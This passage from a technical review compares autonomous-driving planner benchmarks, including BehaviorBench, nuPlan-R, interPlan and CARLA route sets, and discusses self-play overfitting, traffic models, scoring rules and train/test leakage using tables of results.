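Here $A$ is 1 after an at-fault collision, $R$ is 1 if the ego vehicle leaves the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reaches the goal. Otherwise each is 0. The remaining terms run from 0 to 1. $C$ falls with hard acceleration and jerky driving, $L$ is the share of time the car points within 15 degrees of its lane's direction, and $M$ falls as the car strays from the centre line. Missing the goal therefore lowers the score as much as an at-fault collision does.

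The tables below give mean scores multiplied by 100. The hybrid combines PDM-Closed with the self-play policy. Scores for the hybrid and the self-play planner are averages over three training runs.

| Interactive set: traffic | IDM planner | PDM-Closed | Self-play planner | SMART planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 24.1 | 45.1 | 28.1 | 57.1 |
| Self-play | 20.6 | 29.2 | 59.5 | 33.8 | 74.0 |
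| SMART | 15.7 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.8 | 62.9 |
| Log replay | 12.2 | 20.7 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 52.4 |
| Aggressive | 11.2 | 20.8 | 46.5 | 23.7 | 53.2 |
| Normal | 8.0 | 14.0 | 42.6 | 18.8 | 47.0 |
| Cautious | 5.4 | 8.4 | 40.1 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Mixture | 7.8 | 12.7 | 42.6 | 14.9 | 44.9 |

| Random set: traffic | IDM planner | PDM-Closed | Self-play planner | SMART planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
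| IDM | 55.4 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 48.1 | 69.1 |
| Self-play | 59.1 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 48.5 | 75.4 |
| SMART | 52.9 | 61.1 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 68.2 |
| Log replay | 50.8 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 50.1 | 65.1 |
| Aggressive | 49.5 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 41.7 | 63.3 |
| Normal | 46.6 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 38.9 | 61.7 |
| Cautious | 42.2 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 32.9 | 55.5 |
| Mixture | 46.0 | 51.6 | 55.4 | 36.6 | 60.3 |

On the interactive set, the self-play planner beats PDM-Closed in every kind of traffic. On the random set, PDM-Closed leads in IDM, self-play, SMART and replayed traffic, while the self-play planner leads in the other four. A researcher who tested only on the random set with IDM traffic would rank PDM-Closed higher, but changing either the scenarios or the traffic could reverse the ranking.

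Distelzweig and colleagues write that, excluding the hybrid, the self-play planner scores best against every kind of traffic on the interactive set. The SMART planner is slightly ahead under log replay, though by less than the typical spread between training runs.

### Has the self-play planner adapted to its own traffic?

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play planners overfit to their training opponents, meaning that they learn to drive among one kind of driver and do worse among others. The fall from 59.5 to 45.1 is not enough to establish this, because every planner in the tables scores lower in IDM traffic than in self-play traffic. A fairer measure subtracts the change that other planners show. Write $H$ for a score in the traffic that the planner trained in and $A$ for a score in the alternative traffic:

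$$\text{home advantage}=(H_{\text{own}}-A_{\text{own}})-(H_{\text{others}}-A_{\text{others}})$$

The self-play planner loses 14.4 points on the interactive set, while the IDM, PDM-Closed and SMART planners lose an average of 5.4, so the self-play planner has a home advantage of about nine points. In percentage terms, however, the self-play planner scores 32% higher in self-play traffic than in IDM traffic, and the IDM planner scores 36% higher. Whether the self-play planner shows a home advantage therefore depends on whether one compares points or percentages.

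Collisions are clearer evidence, and the next table gives the share of interactive runs with an at-fault collision. The self-play planner's figures appear to come from one training run.

| Traffic | PDM-Closed | Self-play planner | SMART planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.9% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| IDM | 1.7% | 4.0% | 14.3% |
| SMART | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Log replay | 3.1% | 21.2% | 8.7% |
| Cautious | 6.9% | 5.1% | 35.7% |

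The SMART planner collides four times as often in IDM traffic as in self-play traffic, even though it never trained in self-play traffic. Self-play cars are apparently easier for every planner to avoid. But with the same change of traffic, the self-play planner's collision rate rises eightfold, from below PDM-Closed's to more than twice as high. When SMART traffic replaces self-play traffic, PDM-Closed does about as well as before, while the self-play planner collides nine times as often. These changes are hard to explain without some adaptation by the self-play planner to self-play cars.

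Longer training did not help. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the planner saved at points up to 100 billion training steps. Collisions in its own traffic stayed near zero. In IDM traffic, they remained about ten times as frequent and did not fall steadily. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap between the two collision rates.

Part of the difference between kinds of traffic may come from density. Each kind starts at the same density, but the ego vehicle may meet different densities later because the simulator removes a car once it reaches its goal. Self-play cars trained to reach their goals probably do so quickly and leave the road emptier, while cautious cars stay and block it. That would help explain why, on both sets, every planner scores higher in self-play traffic than in cautious traffic.

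### Why the scenario set changes the ranking

Distelzweig and colleagues interpret the interactive set as a test of negotiation with other drivers, which PDM-Closed fails because it is too conservative. The way they selected the scenarios suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The interactivity score is a weighted sum of six features, each capped at 1:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
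| Other road users whose recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's | 0.30 |
| Time with less than three seconds to a collision | 0.20 |
| Changes in the ego vehicle's acceleration near others | 0.15 |
| Changes in its steering near others | 0.15 |
| Road users within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 |

They then halve the sum unless reaching the goal requires a lane change or a turn. A scenario with a sum of 0.7 that needs neither drops to 0.35 and ranks below one with a sum of 0.4 that needs a lane change. The selection therefore favours lane changes, which PDM-Closed's design does not allow. A car must come within two metres of the goal to reach it, and lanes are usually more than three metres wide, so PDM-Closed scores zero if the goal is at the centre of the next lane, however well it handles other cars.

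The detailed results fit this explanation. In IDM traffic, PDM-Closed reached its goal in 67.7% of random runs but only 24.8% of interactive ones. Its at-fault collision rate hardly changed, at 1.2% and 1.7%. *Dash2Sim* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated work zones, where PDM-Closed had far fewer collisions than the other planners but made little progress.

However, the multiplier also favours turns, which PDM-Closed can make. Some of its failures probably come from waiting too long for a gap, and reporting separately on scenarios whose goal lies in the ego vehicle's own lane would show how many. Comparing it with a rule-based planner that can change lanes would also be useful.

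The score formula also affects the ranking. On the random set with IDM traffic, the self-play planner reached its goal in 92.2% of runs, far more often than PDM-Closed, and caused only slightly more collisions. It still scored lower because its driving is rough. With its average values for comfort, alignment and centring (0.26, 0.79 and 0.63), a completed run scores about 64 points, compared with about 93 for PDM-Closed's average values. If the score counted only safe arrivals, the self-play planner would lead on both sets.

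BehaviorBench also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs. Recorded drivers obeyed real signals, but the planner gets no information about them, so it may enter a junction on what was a red light and meet replayed cross-traffic that had a green. The missing signals could help explain the self-play planner's 21.2% collision rate under log replay, as could replayed cars never braking for it. The fault rule makes this worse because it puts the ego vehicle at fault for closing in on a car ahead of it, even if a real driver would have yielded.

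### GigaFlow's varied rewards

Distelzweig and colleagues describe GigaFlow as a compelling solution to overfitting. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained this system entirely by self-play, on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). At the start of each run, every car draws its own reward weights and receives them as input, so the penalty for a collision may be large for one car and small for another. A single network therefore learns many driving styles, and each copy has to drive among copies with different styles.

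BehaviorBench uses this method for its aggressive, normal and cautious cars, drawing ten values for each car. The aggressive style has a tenth of the normal collision penalty and a speed limit of 45 m/s. The cautious style has a limit of 10 m/s and loses reward whenever it comes within eight seconds of a collision. The weights change behaviour. When the normal style drove the ego vehicle in IDM traffic, cutting its collision penalty to a tenth raised at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9% of interactive runs.

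The same experiment casts doubt on varied rewards as a remedy at this scale. The normal style's 3.7% is hardly better than the 4.0% of the planner trained without varied rewards. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two planners also differ in their other reward terms and in how they control the car.

Distelzweig and colleagues did not test GigaFlow itself, which trained on much more simulated driving than BehaviorBench's policies did. GigaFlow simulates 42 years of driving per hour, or about 10,000 years over its ten days of training. BehaviorBench's policies trained for 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 320 years.

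Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that GigaFlow's planner averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. According to Sisask and colleagues, GigaFlow's figure for the distance between incidents comes from a self-play evaluation, so it does not measure performance among other kinds of drivers. GigaFlow's results on outside tests are better evidence of that performance. On nuPlan's Val14 set with IDM traffic, its planner scored 93.8 and the BehaviorBench self-play planner scored 67.2. Those results show that self-play can produce a planner that works in unfamiliar traffic, but not how much of that success comes from varied rewards rather than more training or a better reward.

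Sisask and colleagues tried to rebuild GigaFlow with varied rewards and a smaller network, training on a map of Tartu in Estonia. On three sets of CARLA routes, their model that was better at avoiding collisions scored 29, 17 and 23, against 93, 99 and 92 for GigaFlow. It collided with other vehicles about as rarely as GigaFlow did, but lost most of its points for leaving the route, getting stuck and breaking rules at signals and stop signs. Its collision avoidance therefore carried over to CARLA's traffic, but the experiment cannot show whether the varied rewards were responsible, because it did not include a version trained on fixed rewards.

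Varied rewards can also lower a policy's goal score. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports a score of 94.7% for a policy with three varied reward weights, compared with 99.3% for plain self-play. The variety in GigaFlow is also limited because, as *SHRED* (2026) points out, its road users all share the same motion model and the same way of setting goals.

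Training can also mix different kinds of traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a planner trained among recorded and IDM cars with one that also trained with up to ten copies of itself. The two planners had similar average scores over six closed-loop tests, so adding self-play brought no consistent advantage.

### Collisions that log replay causes

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many collisions come from the replayed traffic rather than the planner. Its simulator rebuilds recorded streets in 3D and renders the camera and laser-scanner data that the planners need. Four planners drove 55 scenes from three starting positions per scene, once with log replay and once with reactive traffic. Four runs failed for technical reasons, leaving 656 matched pairs.

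In the reactive version, each recorded car follows its recorded path and timing until something blocks it. IDM then makes it brake, and it later catches up with the recorded timing. The simulator adds cars if fewer than five are moving near the ego vehicle. A collision counts as the planner's fault unless the ego vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

| Planner | At fault, log replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, log replay | Not at fault, reactive |
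|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All runs | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Reactive traffic removed nearly all the collisions that were not the planner's fault. Under log replay, 98% of these were rear-end collisions. Typically, the ego vehicle drove more slowly than the human had, and the replayed car behind kept its recorded speed and hit it. The ego vehicle had braked hard beforehand in only 6% of these rear-end collisions, so sudden stops were not the main cause.

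At-fault collisions rose by four per 100 runs (95% interval −2 to +10). Li and colleagues conclude that log replay under-counts the collisions that planners cause. Collisions rose for all four planners, but the interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that conclusion.

Run length could also explain part of the rise. Li and colleagues describe runs as ending at any vehicle collision, but their sample settings file ends a run only when the planner is at fault. If any collision ends a run, a rear-end collision in log replay would cut the run short before the planner had time to cause a collision itself. Reporting at-fault collisions per minute of driving would correct for this.

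Reactive traffic does not always reduce collisions. *REINS* (2026) used recordings of German highways and switched cars within 50 metres of the ego vehicle to IDM once they began to interact. The collision rate rose from 6.1% to 6.9% for its own planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for the strongest comparison planner. In *Dash2Sim*'s work zones, scores were almost the same with and without reactive traffic. The effect depends on the scenes, the planner and how the reactive cars work.

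BehaviorBench and Li and colleagues' test also use different fault rules, so their at-fault rates are not directly comparable. If another car drives into the side of an ego vehicle that is moving straight ahead in its lane, only Li and colleagues' rule counts the collision as the planner's fault.

### Replacing IDM traffic with a learned model

*nuPlan-R* keeps nuPlan's scenarios and score but replaces the IDM cars with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into trajectories step by step. The model drives only the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, chosen by distance, relative speed and heading. The rest follow their recorded trajectories. The benchmark uses one random set of scenarios and one hard set.

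| Planner | Random set: IDM traffic | Random set: learned traffic | Hard set: IDM traffic | Hard set: learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| GC-PGP | 56.5 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Urban Driver | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| RasterModel | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
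| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

All three planners that use rules lost points, and every learned planner except RasterModel gained points. Diffusion Planner replaced PDM-Hybrid as the top scorer on the hard set. PDM-Closed stayed first on the random set and lost only one point.

*nuPlan-R* attributes the losses to rule-based planners' reliance on IDM's simple behaviour. Earlier results only partly support this. On Val14, PDM-Closed scored about the same under log replay as in IDM traffic, so it can do well without IDM cars. On the hard set, it may instead handle poorly cars that cut in or stop unexpectedly, which the learned model can produce and IDM mostly cannot.

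The last row of the table suggests another reason for the learned planners' gains. The recorded human path cannot adapt, yet it gained 18 points on the random set. Many of the cars in *nuPlan-R* replay the recording, and the others follow a model trained to resemble it, so a path that was safe in the original traffic usually stays safe. This also favours planners that imitate the recorded driver. Testing a reinforcement-learned planner such as CaRL, which does not copy human paths, would help separate this advantage from skill in dealing with other cars.

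### Testing planners in several kinds of traffic

A useful test runs every planner in every kind of traffic from the same starting positions, and marks which pairings of planner and traffic occurred in training. It should include at least one traffic model that none of the planners trained or tuned with. A fixed rule-based planner shows how hard each kind of traffic is, and the recorded human path shows how far the traffic has moved away from the recording. Researchers can then calculate how much better a planner does in the traffic it trained with, instead of attributing every drop in performance to overfitting. They should also record the density around the ego vehicle throughout each run, because some traffic clears the road faster.

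A results table should list at-fault collisions separately from other collisions, and include the rule for assigning fault and the time or distance driven. The other collisions still matter because, if they persist in reactive traffic, the planner may be driving in a way that others cannot anticipate. Watching a sample of both kinds also reveals cases that the rule misclassifies, such as a replayed car that drives across the ego vehicle's path.

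The simulated traffic itself needs to be tested against recordings of real driving. Distelzweig and colleagues used a standard realism score, which compares speeds, accelerations, distances to other road users and positions on the road with those in recordings. On the interactive set, the recordings themselves scored 0.80 and random movement 0.41. SMART scored 0.74, the aggressive, normal and cautious styles 0.68 to 0.69, IDM 0.67 and plain self-play 0.64. The self-play planner got its best result, 59.5, in plain self-play traffic, which was the least realistic of the eight types by this measure.

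Simulated cars that make no errors can still be unrealistic. In *nuPlan-R*'s comparison, IDM cars never left the road, while the recorded cars did so in 4.4% of cases and the learned ones in 4.8%. Some of the recorded departures may be errors in the map or the labels, but IDM cars also matched the recordings much less closely than the learned cars did in how near they came to colliding.

These statistics do not test how traffic responds to an unusual planner. Distelzweig and colleagues let one model drive every car, including the ego vehicle, when they measured the realism score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their reactive traffic with real driving. Researchers could test this directly by making the ego vehicle brake, hesitate at a junction or merge into a short gap, then comparing the other cars' reaction times and braking with recordings of people in similar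 situations. If two traffic models pass this test but the planners rank differently under each, researchers should report both rankings, because an average would depend on how many versions of each kind of traffic they included.

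## Telling generalisation from tuning to a scenario set

Even if a planner does well among several kinds of simulated drivers, its score may depend on the particular scenarios in the test. Its developers may have trained it on nearly the same scenes, kept the version that happened to score best, copied the scoring formula into the planner, or used a test with few hard cases. Developers can do any of these in good faith, but each can raise a score without making the planner better in new conditions.

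| How the score can rise | Trace in the results | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenes nearly copy the test scenes | Errors stay low on new samples from familiar places and jump in new places | Separate training and test by location, recording or type of behaviour |
| Developers choose settings by repeated scoring | The chosen version does worse on fresh scenarios of the same kind | Score the final version once, on scenarios nobody has used |
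| The planner contains the benchmark's metric | Its lead shrinks under another metric | Rescore the same runs with a different formula |
| The scenarios are mostly easy | A very simple planner does almost as well | Run a simple planner, split scores by scenario type, add cases that need other manoeuvres |

### Training on near-copies

In *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiar places help motion prediction. They recorded 17.5 hours of drone video at six busy sites in Taiwan and split it into training and test data in three ways. The error below is the final displacement error plus a penalty if the model gave its best forecast a low probability.

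| Test scenes | MTR model | Wayformer model |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the training sites | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Training sites, at quieter hours | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| New sites | 1.17 | 1.53 |

With a random split, scenes from the same few minutes of video can appear in both the training and test data. The error more than doubled at new sites, so a researcher who used only the random split would have badly overestimated these models. Some of the increase could be because the new sites are harder, which could be checked by training a model at those sites. A model trained in the morning rush did just as well before noon, so traffic volume mattered far less than location.

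Simulated scenarios can be near-copies too. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues built 24 types of highway scenario, such as a car cutting in, and varied the speeds, distances and timings. Two cut-ins that differ by a tenth of a second are practically the same test, so the researchers fixed the test's parameters first and excluded them when drawing training scenarios. A stricter split would exclude a whole range from training, such as every cut-in that takes less than two seconds.

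Li, Peng and colleagues studied memorised roads in an early paper, *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020). Their simulator PGDrive, the forerunner of MetaDrive, assembles each map from road blocks according to a random seed. They trained planners on between 1 and 1,000 maps and tested them all on maps from other seeds. Planners trained on a single map did well on it and poorly on the test maps. As the number of training maps grew, training scores fell and test scores rose until they were nearly equal. Collisions followed the same pattern, so a low crash rate on a few familiar maps did not predict the crash rate on new ones.

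Li and colleagues also compared a planner trained on 300 one-block maps with one trained on 100 three-block maps. Both mastered their training maps, but the one trained on one-block maps did worse on new three-block maps. A planner that passes separate tests on a roundabout, a merge and an intersection may therefore still fail on a road that links them.

### Choosing settings by repeated scoring

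Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a planner that are all equally good, and their scores on one scenario set differ by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above their true level on average. In general,

$$\text{expected inflation}=c_n\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $c_n$ depends on the number of versions: about 1.2 for 5 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. This assumes normally distributed, independent scores. Versions of one planner usually resemble each other, which makes the inflation smaller.

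A small inflation in scores can change the ranking at the top of Val14. Mosaic leads GIGAFLOW there by 94.2 to 93.8 in reactive traffic, a gap equal to about four of the 1,118 scenarios changing from zero to full marks. To check whether Mosaic's lead depended on the weights in its scoring function, Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled two of them. The scores ranged from 93.85 to 94.18 and were highest with the weights they had chosen. They conclude that the gains do not depend on tuning these weights to Val14. The narrow range supports this, but the check used Val14 itself, and the spread in scores is nearly as large as the lead over GIGAFLOW.

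*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* contains a better check. Its researchers saved many versions of a planner during training and chose those with the best combinations of success and resemblance to human driving. They then ran the chosen versions on 800 scenarios they had not used for training or selection. Success rates stayed close to the original ones, so selection had inflated them very little. The resemblance scores moved slightly more, but the score for recorded human driving also changed with the new scenarios, from 0.858 to 0.860 in Singapore.

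Repeated scoring can also happen across a whole field. If 50 groups each publish a result on the same public scenarios, the top score is probably somewhat inflated by luck, even if every group tested only once.

### Building the metric into the planner

PDM-Closed and Mosaic both choose between trajectories using functions that resemble nuPlan's own score. Every planner that compares options needs some objective, and safety, progress and comfort are sensible ones. But a planner that uses such a function may overlook the same problems as the metric. Mosaic's checker, for example, rejects a trajectory only if it predicts an at-fault collision. It may accept one that makes another car likely to hit the ego vehicle, and nuPlan's score would not penalise the resulting collision either.

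Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of metric may affect how planners rank. They ran PDM-Closed and IDM on nuPlan data with log replay, using a version of nuPlan's score without the penalty for leaving the road. IDM scored 0.85 and PDM-Closed 0.83, whereas PDM-Closed leads by 17 points on Val14. PDM-Closed had fewer at-fault collisions (0.6% of runs against 1.6%) but lost marks for comfort. The simulation framework and scenarios also differed from those used for Val14, so the metric may explain only part of the change.

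Rescoring stored runs with a different formula would isolate the effect of the metric, because the driving stays the same. If a planner leads under nuPlan's formula but not under one that counts every collision and ignores comfort, its advantage may come largely from tuning to nuPlan's formula.

### Why lane-following nearly solves Val14

An easy scenario set can hide large differences between planners. Zhang and colleagues trained two planners in ordinary highway traffic and tested them on new scenarios of the same kind. The planners passed 78.3% and 78.4% of these scenarios. On scenarios designed around specific conflicts, such as a cut-in or a blocked merge, they passed 45.3% and 69.6%.

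Val14 has a similar weakness. The table lists its 14 scenario types with PDM-Closed's scores in reactive traffic. The scores come from Le Large and colleagues, who ran PDM-Closed with Mosaic's collision checker.

| Scenario type | Scenarios | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|
| High sideways acceleration | 96 | 88.0 |
| Starting a right turn | 98 | 89.1 |
| Starting a left turn | 100 | 89.4 |
| Near several vehicles | 85 | 89.8 |
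| Low speed | 100 | 90.8 |
| Crossing a pick-up or drop-off area | 99 | 91.6 |
| Going straight on at traffic lights | 98 | 92.3 |
| Waiting for a pedestrian | 53 | 92.7 |
| Changing lane | 70 | 94.3 |
| High speed | 99 | 94.5 |
| Following a vehicle | 15 | 94.5 |
| Stationary in traffic | 98 | 96.4 |
| Stopping behind a vehicle | 93 | 99.0 |
| Behind a long vehicle | 14 | 100.0 |

In most of these situations, a planner only has to follow its lane at a suitable speed. Even a turn at a junction follows a centre line from the map. PDM-Closed scores 94.3 in the lane-change scenarios, although it cannot change lanes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) explain that the human driver changed lane but the route did not require it. They examined the lane-change scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 90 and found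 that it had got stuck in a pick-up zone, driven uncomfortably or made slow progress.

They also looked at the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60:

| Cause of the low score | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in the recording | 7 |
| IDM cars behaved unsafely, for instance by running a red light | 8 |
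| Basic planner failure, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a pedestrian who followed the recording | 6 |
| Collision with an IDM car that ignored a merging lane | 4 |

More than half of these (28) result from faults in the data or the simulation. Le Large and colleagues found much the same among Mosaic's 16 remaining at-fault collisions. No planner could have avoided ten of them, and another car caused two more. Val14's lowest-scoring cases would therefore make a poor test of difficult driving.

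### interPlan: obstacles and compulsory lane changes

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan by altering nuPlan scenes to make 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types. In some, they added a construction zone, a crash site or a parked vehicle that the ego vehicle must nudge around or overtake using the oncoming lane. In others, a pedestrian steps into the road as the ego vehicle approaches, usually where a driver could expect it, such as at a bus stop. The last three types require lane changes in low, medium and high traffic density, with cars in each lane at most 100, 50 and 33 metres apart, respectively. Some of those cars brake only once the ego vehicle is fully in their lane.

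The scoring also differs from nuPlan's. The weighted average includes the share of required lane changes completed, and a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. Driving in the oncoming lane carries no penalty in the overtaking and crash scenarios. None of the planners was trained on the altered scenes.

Le Large and colleagues report these scores on both sets with reactive traffic:

| Planner | Kind | Val14 | interPlan | Points lost |
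|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92.1 | 41.2 | 50.9 |
| PDM-Hybrid | hybrid | 92.1 | 41.6 | 50.5 |
| IDM | rule-based | 77.3 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 82.4 | 24.7 | 57.7 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 | 48.4 |
| PDM-Open | imitation | 54.2 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Mosaic | hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 | 40.1 |
| Recorded human path | – | 80.3 | 14.8 | 65.6 |

One reading is that the planners generalise poorly. Diffusion Planner lost about 12 points more than IDM and ended level with PDM-Open, which receives no data on other vehicles or obstacles. Some earlier learned planners also failed in scenes that simple rules handled well, as the scores by type from Hallgarten and colleagues show:

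| Scenario type | IDM | PDM-Closed | GC-PGP (learned) | DTPP (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Crash site | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 66 | 48 | 0 | 44 |
| Nudging past a parked vehicle | 0 | 74 | 0 | 10 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane change, low density | 61 | 62 | 18 | 40 |
| Lane change, medium density | 61 | 62 | 16 | 36 |
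| Lane change, high density | 61 | 62 | 44 | 34 |

In scenarios with pedestrians, IDM scored 66 by braking in its lane, while GC-PGP scored 0. In the lane-change scenarios, IDM never collided, but the learned planner Urban Driver avoided collisions in only 47% of them. Since IDM is just a lane-following rule, Urban Driver's crashes can't be blamed on the difficulty of the scenes.

The other reading is that interPlan is simply a different and harder test. The recorded human path lost 66 points, more than any planner, because the driver never encountered the added obstacles or the new goals. PDM-Closed and IDM lost points there because they cannot change lanes, a limitation already clear from their designs. When Hallgarten and colleagues let a language model choose the lane or manoeuvre and PDM-Closed carry it out, the overall score rose from 42 to 53.

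interPlan also awards many points for staying in lane. PDM-Closed never reached the goal lane in any of the 30 lane-change scenarios but still averaged 62 in them, which supplies more than half of its total. If those runs had scored zero, its total would be about 19. A version of IDM that can change lanes reached the goal lane in 52% of these scenarios and had the same total as plain IDM, 31, partly because it sometimes collided or left the road.

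The results for GC-PGP and Urban Driver are good evidence of poor generalisation, while PDM-Closed's fall in score mostly reflects a change in the required manoeuvres. Both causes probably affect Diffusion Planner, though its extra loss of 12 points is uncertain because the test has only ten scenarios per type. Training a copy of the planner on similar altered scenes would help separate the two causes. interPlan has no recorded human solutions to imitate, so the copy would have to learn by reinforcement or from another planner.

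### The same planners on several CARLA route sets

In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran eight planners on four sets of CARLA routes under one scoring system. The score multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions. TF++ drives using a camera and a laser scanner, while the other planners discussed below receive exact positions from the simulator.

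| Planner | 42Routes | Town05 Short | Town05 Long | Longest6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (rule-based) | 86.4 | 86.9 | 50.7 | 64.0 |
| PlanT 2.0 (imitation) | 89.6 | 84.1 | 56.1 | 70.6 |
| CaRL (reinforcement) | 72.4 | 83.8 | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| TF++ (imitation) | 66.4 | 90.2 | 55.3 | 2.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 29.4 | 51.3 | 14.2 | 15.6 |

Three planners each came first on at least one set. CaRL scored 17 points below PlanT 2.0 on 42Routes but 17 points above it on Town05 Long, so a paper that used only one of these sets could have reported either planner as clearly better, depending on the set.

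TF++'s score of 2.5 on Longest6 looks more like a technical failure than poor generalisation. It completed 97.5% of the distance on 42Routes but only 4.6% on Longest6, although both sets use the same six towns. Some of TF++'s developers also helped create Longest6. Atasever and colleagues do not explain the result, but it affects one of their main conclusions, that exact positions help most on long routes. TF++ averages 53.6 over the four sets, compared with 72 to 75 for the best three planners. Without Longest6, it averages 70.6, compared with their 75 to 77. It also beat PDM-Lite on Town05 Long.

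Diffusion Planner was trained on nuPlan, and a conversion layer translated CARLA's data into the planner's input format. The low scores show that this combination does not transfer well, but they cannot separate the effect of the new roads from that of the conversion.

The scores by scenario vary even more:

| Scenario | PlanT 2.0 | CaRL | TF++ | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a parking space | 100.0 | 51.9 | 84.7 | 0.8 |
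| Left turn at traffic lights | 87.9 | 18.0 | 92.9 | 90.4 |
| Slow hazard at the side of the lane | 12.5 | 46.5 | 25.8 | 92.0 |
| Parked obstacle on a two-way road | 97.9 | 41.2 | 62.6 | 17.5 |
| Construction on a two-way road | 8.9 | 7.3 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

On two-way roads, PlanT 2.0 almost always got past a parked obstacle but nearly always did badly at a construction site. If it had learned a general way to pass a blocked lane, the two scores should be closer. None of the eight planners averaged above 36 across the seven obstacle scenarios. Reporting results by scenario exposes weaknesses that a route average would hide, although a single scenario's score may depend on just a few runs.

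### When the new condition is harder or easier

Chen and colleagues also tested planners in 4,420 log-replay scenarios of Taiwanese traffic, where scooters outnumber cars and about 70% of road users are pedestrians or on two wheels.

| | IDM, nuPlan | IDM, HetroD | PDM-Closed, nuPlan | PDM-Closed, HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Progress | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
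| At-fault collisions | 1.6% | 7.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

More than half of PDM-Closed's collisions on HetroD were sideways contacts with pedestrians or two-wheelers. Its simple forecasts poorly predict the path of a scooter weaving through a queue. Neither planner learned from data, so memorised training scenes cannot explain the drop in performance. The cause may be harder scenes, rules designed for more orderly traffic, or replayed scooters that cannot swerve away. The test also changes density, vehicle mix and road width together, so it does not isolate the effect of density.

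A new condition can also be easier than the old one. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on simulated city streets and roundabouts in Parma, where its average speed was 23 km/h. They tested it on the 40 training locations and ten others, including highway segments with speeds of up to 90 km/h.

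| | Training locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| Stayed on the road | 93.75% | 98% |
| Route completed | 98.1% | 98.3% |

They conclude that the planner generalises reliably, but they also attribute the better scores to the highways, which have fewer tight turns and complicated encounters. Videos show that the car had more trouble staying in the centre of its lane at highway speed. A planner can drive worse and still crash less if the roads are easier. Running the rule-based planner that supplied the training data at both groups of locations would show how much they differ in difficulty. Separate scores for the new city streets would show how well the learned planner performed at unfamiliar junctions.

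The 2.75% collision rate reported for new locations is also inconsistent with the 100 test runs the study describes there, because collisions in 100 runs can only give a whole-number percentage. Either the number of runs or the percentage must be different.

### New cities and new datasets

The drop in UrbanDriver's scores outside Las Vegas was hard to interpret because nobody had trained a copy in each of the other cities for comparison. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* includes that comparison for Boston and Singapore. The table gives the success rates of two imitation-learned planners.

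| Trained in | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% |
| Singapore | 36.7% | 55.5% |

Each planner succeeded about equally often in the city where it was trained, so neither city was much harder for a planner trained there. The Boston planner scored 13 points below the local planner in Singapore, and the Singapore planner scored 19 points below the local planner in Boston. These gaps are therefore good evidence of poor transfer. Driving on the other side of the road explains little of the poor transfer, because mirroring the Singapore map raised the Boston planner's success there by less than two points.

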